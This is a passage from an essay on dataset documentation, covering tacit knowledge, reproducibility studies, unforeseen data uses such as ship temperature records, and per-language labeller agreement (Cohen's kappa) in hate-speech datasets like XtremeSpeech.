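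An archive can't solve this by defining the community it serves as everyone. Underdown and Talboom, of the UK's National Archives, quote Rhianon Bettivia's conclusion that the community "cannot be everybody". If it were, the archive would have to collect an unfeasible amount of explanation or assume that everybody already knows a great deal.

Layered documents, such as Google's Data Cards, can help some of these readers. The statistician could open a layer on how staff decide whom to measure, and the nurses could skip it. Layers can also link to explanations that already exist. Kilbride points out that an archive needs only one explanation of the Comic Sans font, however many documents use it.

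Layers extend the community of readers, but whoever writes them has to know what the new readers don't know. This is hard. The liver specialist, for example, assumed that everybody understood "AFP". Anyone can download a dataset from a site such as Hugging Face, so each maker there also has to decide whom to write for.

### What makers know but don't write down

Even a document written for the right reader can lack tacit knowledge, which is what people know but haven't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the term, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

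In *Data at Work* (2003), Birnholtz and Bietz studied how researchers share data in earthquake engineering, HIV research and space physics. They found that data serve as evidence but also help create and maintain research communities. They argued that systems for sharing data should therefore go beyond metadata and help people talk about the data.

In *New Knowledge from Old Data* (2008), Zimmerman studied ecologists who used data that others had collected. Standard collection methods helped them, but they also needed to know about local conditions, which standards often leave out. Their own fieldwork helped them fill in the gaps. For example, an ecologist who has spent a summer counting seedlings has a good idea of which ones a tired assistant would miss, and so knows what to doubt in someone else's counts, which a statistician might not be able to tell from the description of the method.

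In *Science Friction* (2011), Edwards, Mayernik and colleagues treat metadata as both a product and a conversation. The product is the finished record that accompanies a dataset, and the conversation is the questions, corrections and rough notes scientists use to explain data to each other. After observing several large environmental science projects, they concluded that the product can be powerful but usually needs the conversation as well.

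Rachel the oceanographer had this kind of conversation when she asked someone from the cruise about a jump in the measurements. The answer was short, and it helped because she could ask about exactly what puzzled her.

The argument from tacit knowledge combines two claims. The first is that people know some things they can't put into words, such as an experienced ecologist's sense of which counts look wrong. The second is that makers could have written some things down but didn't. Rachel's case was of the second kind, since one sentence about the instrument would have been enough. So is the context in a company's code and messages, which somebody has already put into words. Better documents can solve the second problem, but the first requires contact with the makers or experience of similar work.

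### Repeating the analyses in *Cognition*

*Data Availability, Reusability, and Analytic Reproducibility* (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2018) shows how much difference contact with authors can make. The researchers chose 35 articles with seemingly reusable data from the psychology journal *Cognition*, which had begun to require authors to share their data. They repeated the reported analyses to try to reproduce 1,324 of the published values, and asked the authors for help when they couldn't.

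| Result | Articles |
|---|---|
| Reproduced every value without the authors' help | 11 |
| Reproduced every value with the authors' help | 11 |
| Could not reproduce at least one value, even with help | 13 |
| Total | 35 |

Help from the original authors doubled the number of articles that Hardwicke and colleagues could fully reproduce. The 13 articles that still failed did so only in part. Of the 1,324 values checked across the study, 64 were still more than 10% off. That is about five per failed article, compared with an average of 38 values checked per article. There was no clear sign that these errors seriously affected the articles' conclusions.

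Much of the missing knowledge was apparently just unwritten. For the 11 articles that needed help, the authors could supply it when asked, so they could probably have put it in a file beside the data. Hardwicke and colleagues blame unclear descriptions of the analyses, poorly prepared data and errors in the articles. Better documentation would help with unclear descriptions, but it can't correct a misreported number.

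Other outsiders will often have a harder time. Under the new policy, 136 of 174 articles stated that their data were available, but only 85 of those had data that seemed reusable. Using data for something new is also harder than repeating an analysis that the makers have described.

Makers also become harder to contact over time. In *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age* (2014), Vines and colleagues tried to find the researchers behind 516 biology articles that were 2 to 22 years old. The odds of finding a working email address fell by 7% a year, so they roughly halved in a decade. This is a good reason for OAIS's rule against relying on named individuals. Makers who answer a question about their data could add the answer to the documentation, so the next reader doesn't need to find them.

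### Uses that nobody foresaw

Gebru and colleagues concede that makers can't foresee every use of a dataset. Makers can't get around this by recording everything about how they produced the data, because there is always more to record. The ward's staff could write down the room temperature, the age of the thermometer and the colour of the walls. To know which of these facts are worth recording, they need some idea of what people will use the data for.

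Sailors measured sea temperature long before anyone used their readings to study global warming. Some measured water hauled up in a bucket, which cooled in the air, while others measured water entering the engine room, where it was warmer. *A large discontinuity in the mid-twentieth century in observed global-mean surface temperature* (Thompson et al., 2008) traces a sudden drop in the global record in 1945 to a change in which countries' ships supplied the readings. During the war, most readings came from American ships, which mainly took engine-room measurements. Afterwards, many more came from British ships, which mainly used buckets.

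A few tenths of a degree would hardly have mattered to a sailor recording the day's weather, so nobody had a reason to warn future climate scientists. The researchers could still find the problem because the records identified the ships' countries, a plain fact about the data's origin that proved useful for a purpose the record keepers had never considered.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) describes a more recent case. It audits datasets that developers can use to train AI models to handle harmful content, or to test whether they do. One was originally made for sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative, and its makers had deleted offensive content while collecting it. Deleting that content does little harm when the goal is to judge sentiment, but people working on safety need it.

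If the makers state what they deleted, a later user can see the problem, even if the makers didn't foresee this use. Layered documents can hold many such details without burdening most readers. If a detail is still missing, the user has to hope that the makers remember it and will answer.

### One figure for four countries

Documentation can also describe a whole collection accurately without describing the part a user needs to know about. Onuoha and colleagues checked what 21 collections and other resources contained in Hausa, Swahili or French. They examined each language in a collection separately, which gave them 25 parts.

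One of the collections is XtremeSpeech, which contains 20,297 social-media passages (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022, *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*). Fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collected passages from their own countries and labelled each as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. The makers published a full data statement, and Onuoha and colleagues call the whole collection's documentation "otherwise exemplary". But they found that labellers' agreement on the Kenyan part was only 0.13, the lowest in the audit.

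That figure is a Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each label 90% of passages "derogatory" and the rest "dangerous", but choose at random which passages get which label. They will both choose "derogatory" for 81% of the passages and "dangerous" for 1%. They will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be 0.

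In XtremeSpeech, a second fact-checker labelled a sample of passages without seeing the first label. The makers give the observed agreement and kappa for each country, from which one can calculate the chance agreement:

| Country | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 85.9% | about 85% | 0.08 |
| Germany | 68.2% | about 51% | 0.35 |
| India | 39.6% | about 32% | 0.11 |
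| Kenya | 58.1% | about 52% | 0.13 |
| All four | 63.0% | about 52% | 0.23 |

Brazil's 85.9% agreement is weak evidence of reliability because 93% of the Brazilian passages are labelled "derogatory", and two people would agree on most of them by chance. A user who saw only the overall kappa of 0.23 would overestimate the reliability of the labels for Brazil, India and Kenya and underestimate it for Germany.

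Maronikolakis and colleagues report the agreement figures for each country in a table near the end of their paper, but their data statement, where a careful user might look first, has none. They also describe Kenya's scores as acceptable. A user needs to know which measure of agreement that judgment depends on, because on another measure Kenya did much better than Brazil or India.

Even a figure for a single country is too broad for some users. Onuoha and colleagues list the agreement score of 0.13 under Swahili, although their table notes that only about 8% of the Kenyan passages (405 of 5,181) are purely in Swahili. Another 2,695 are in English, and 2,081 contain both languages. Someone building a Swahili filter therefore still doesn't know how well the labellers agreed on Swahili passages.

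A single figure for a language can also hide differences within that language's data. Another collection in the audit, UbuntuGuard, contains machine translations of policy documents and conversations. Its makers had set a minimum score of 70 on a measure of translation quality. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, but the Hausa policy documents scored only 66.37 and were released anyway.

Documenting each part would address this problem, and it often takes little work, because makers who have two sets of labels can calculate a kappa for each language in minutes. Onuoha and colleagues want makers to publish a table of the size, origin and label agreement for every language, with a reason for any missing figure. Only six of the 25 parts they examined had an agreement figure. Makers can have a good reason for not measuring agreement, since it would expose a second labeller to abusive posts.

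Makers can't keep dividing a dataset indefinitely, though. The Kenyan fact-checkers labelled 2,500 passages a second time. If 8% of those were purely in Swahili, a kappa for Swahili would be based on about 200 passages, and one for Swahili posts about a particular group might be based on only a few.

A low kappa also doesn't show why people disagreed. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the three categories don't match distinctions local people make. Missing context may be another cause. Under the instructions, a passage is dangerous only if the speaker has a lot of influence over the audience, but the second fact-checker saw only the text. Missing context is unlikely to be the main problem in Kenya, where agreement was 57% for dangerous passages but only 12% for exclusionary ones.

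The makers did find the cause of one disagreement, about which groups the Kenyan passages targeted, by talking to the fact-checkers. One had labelled the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, two ethnic groups in power, as ethnic minorities because political disputes often set them against everyone else. The other didn't see them as minorities. After several discussions they agreed on a new category, "large ethnic groups", and relabelled the passages this might affect. A table of kappas would not have shown what the two fact-checkers meant by "minority", but the makers have written it down, so later users don't have to ask.
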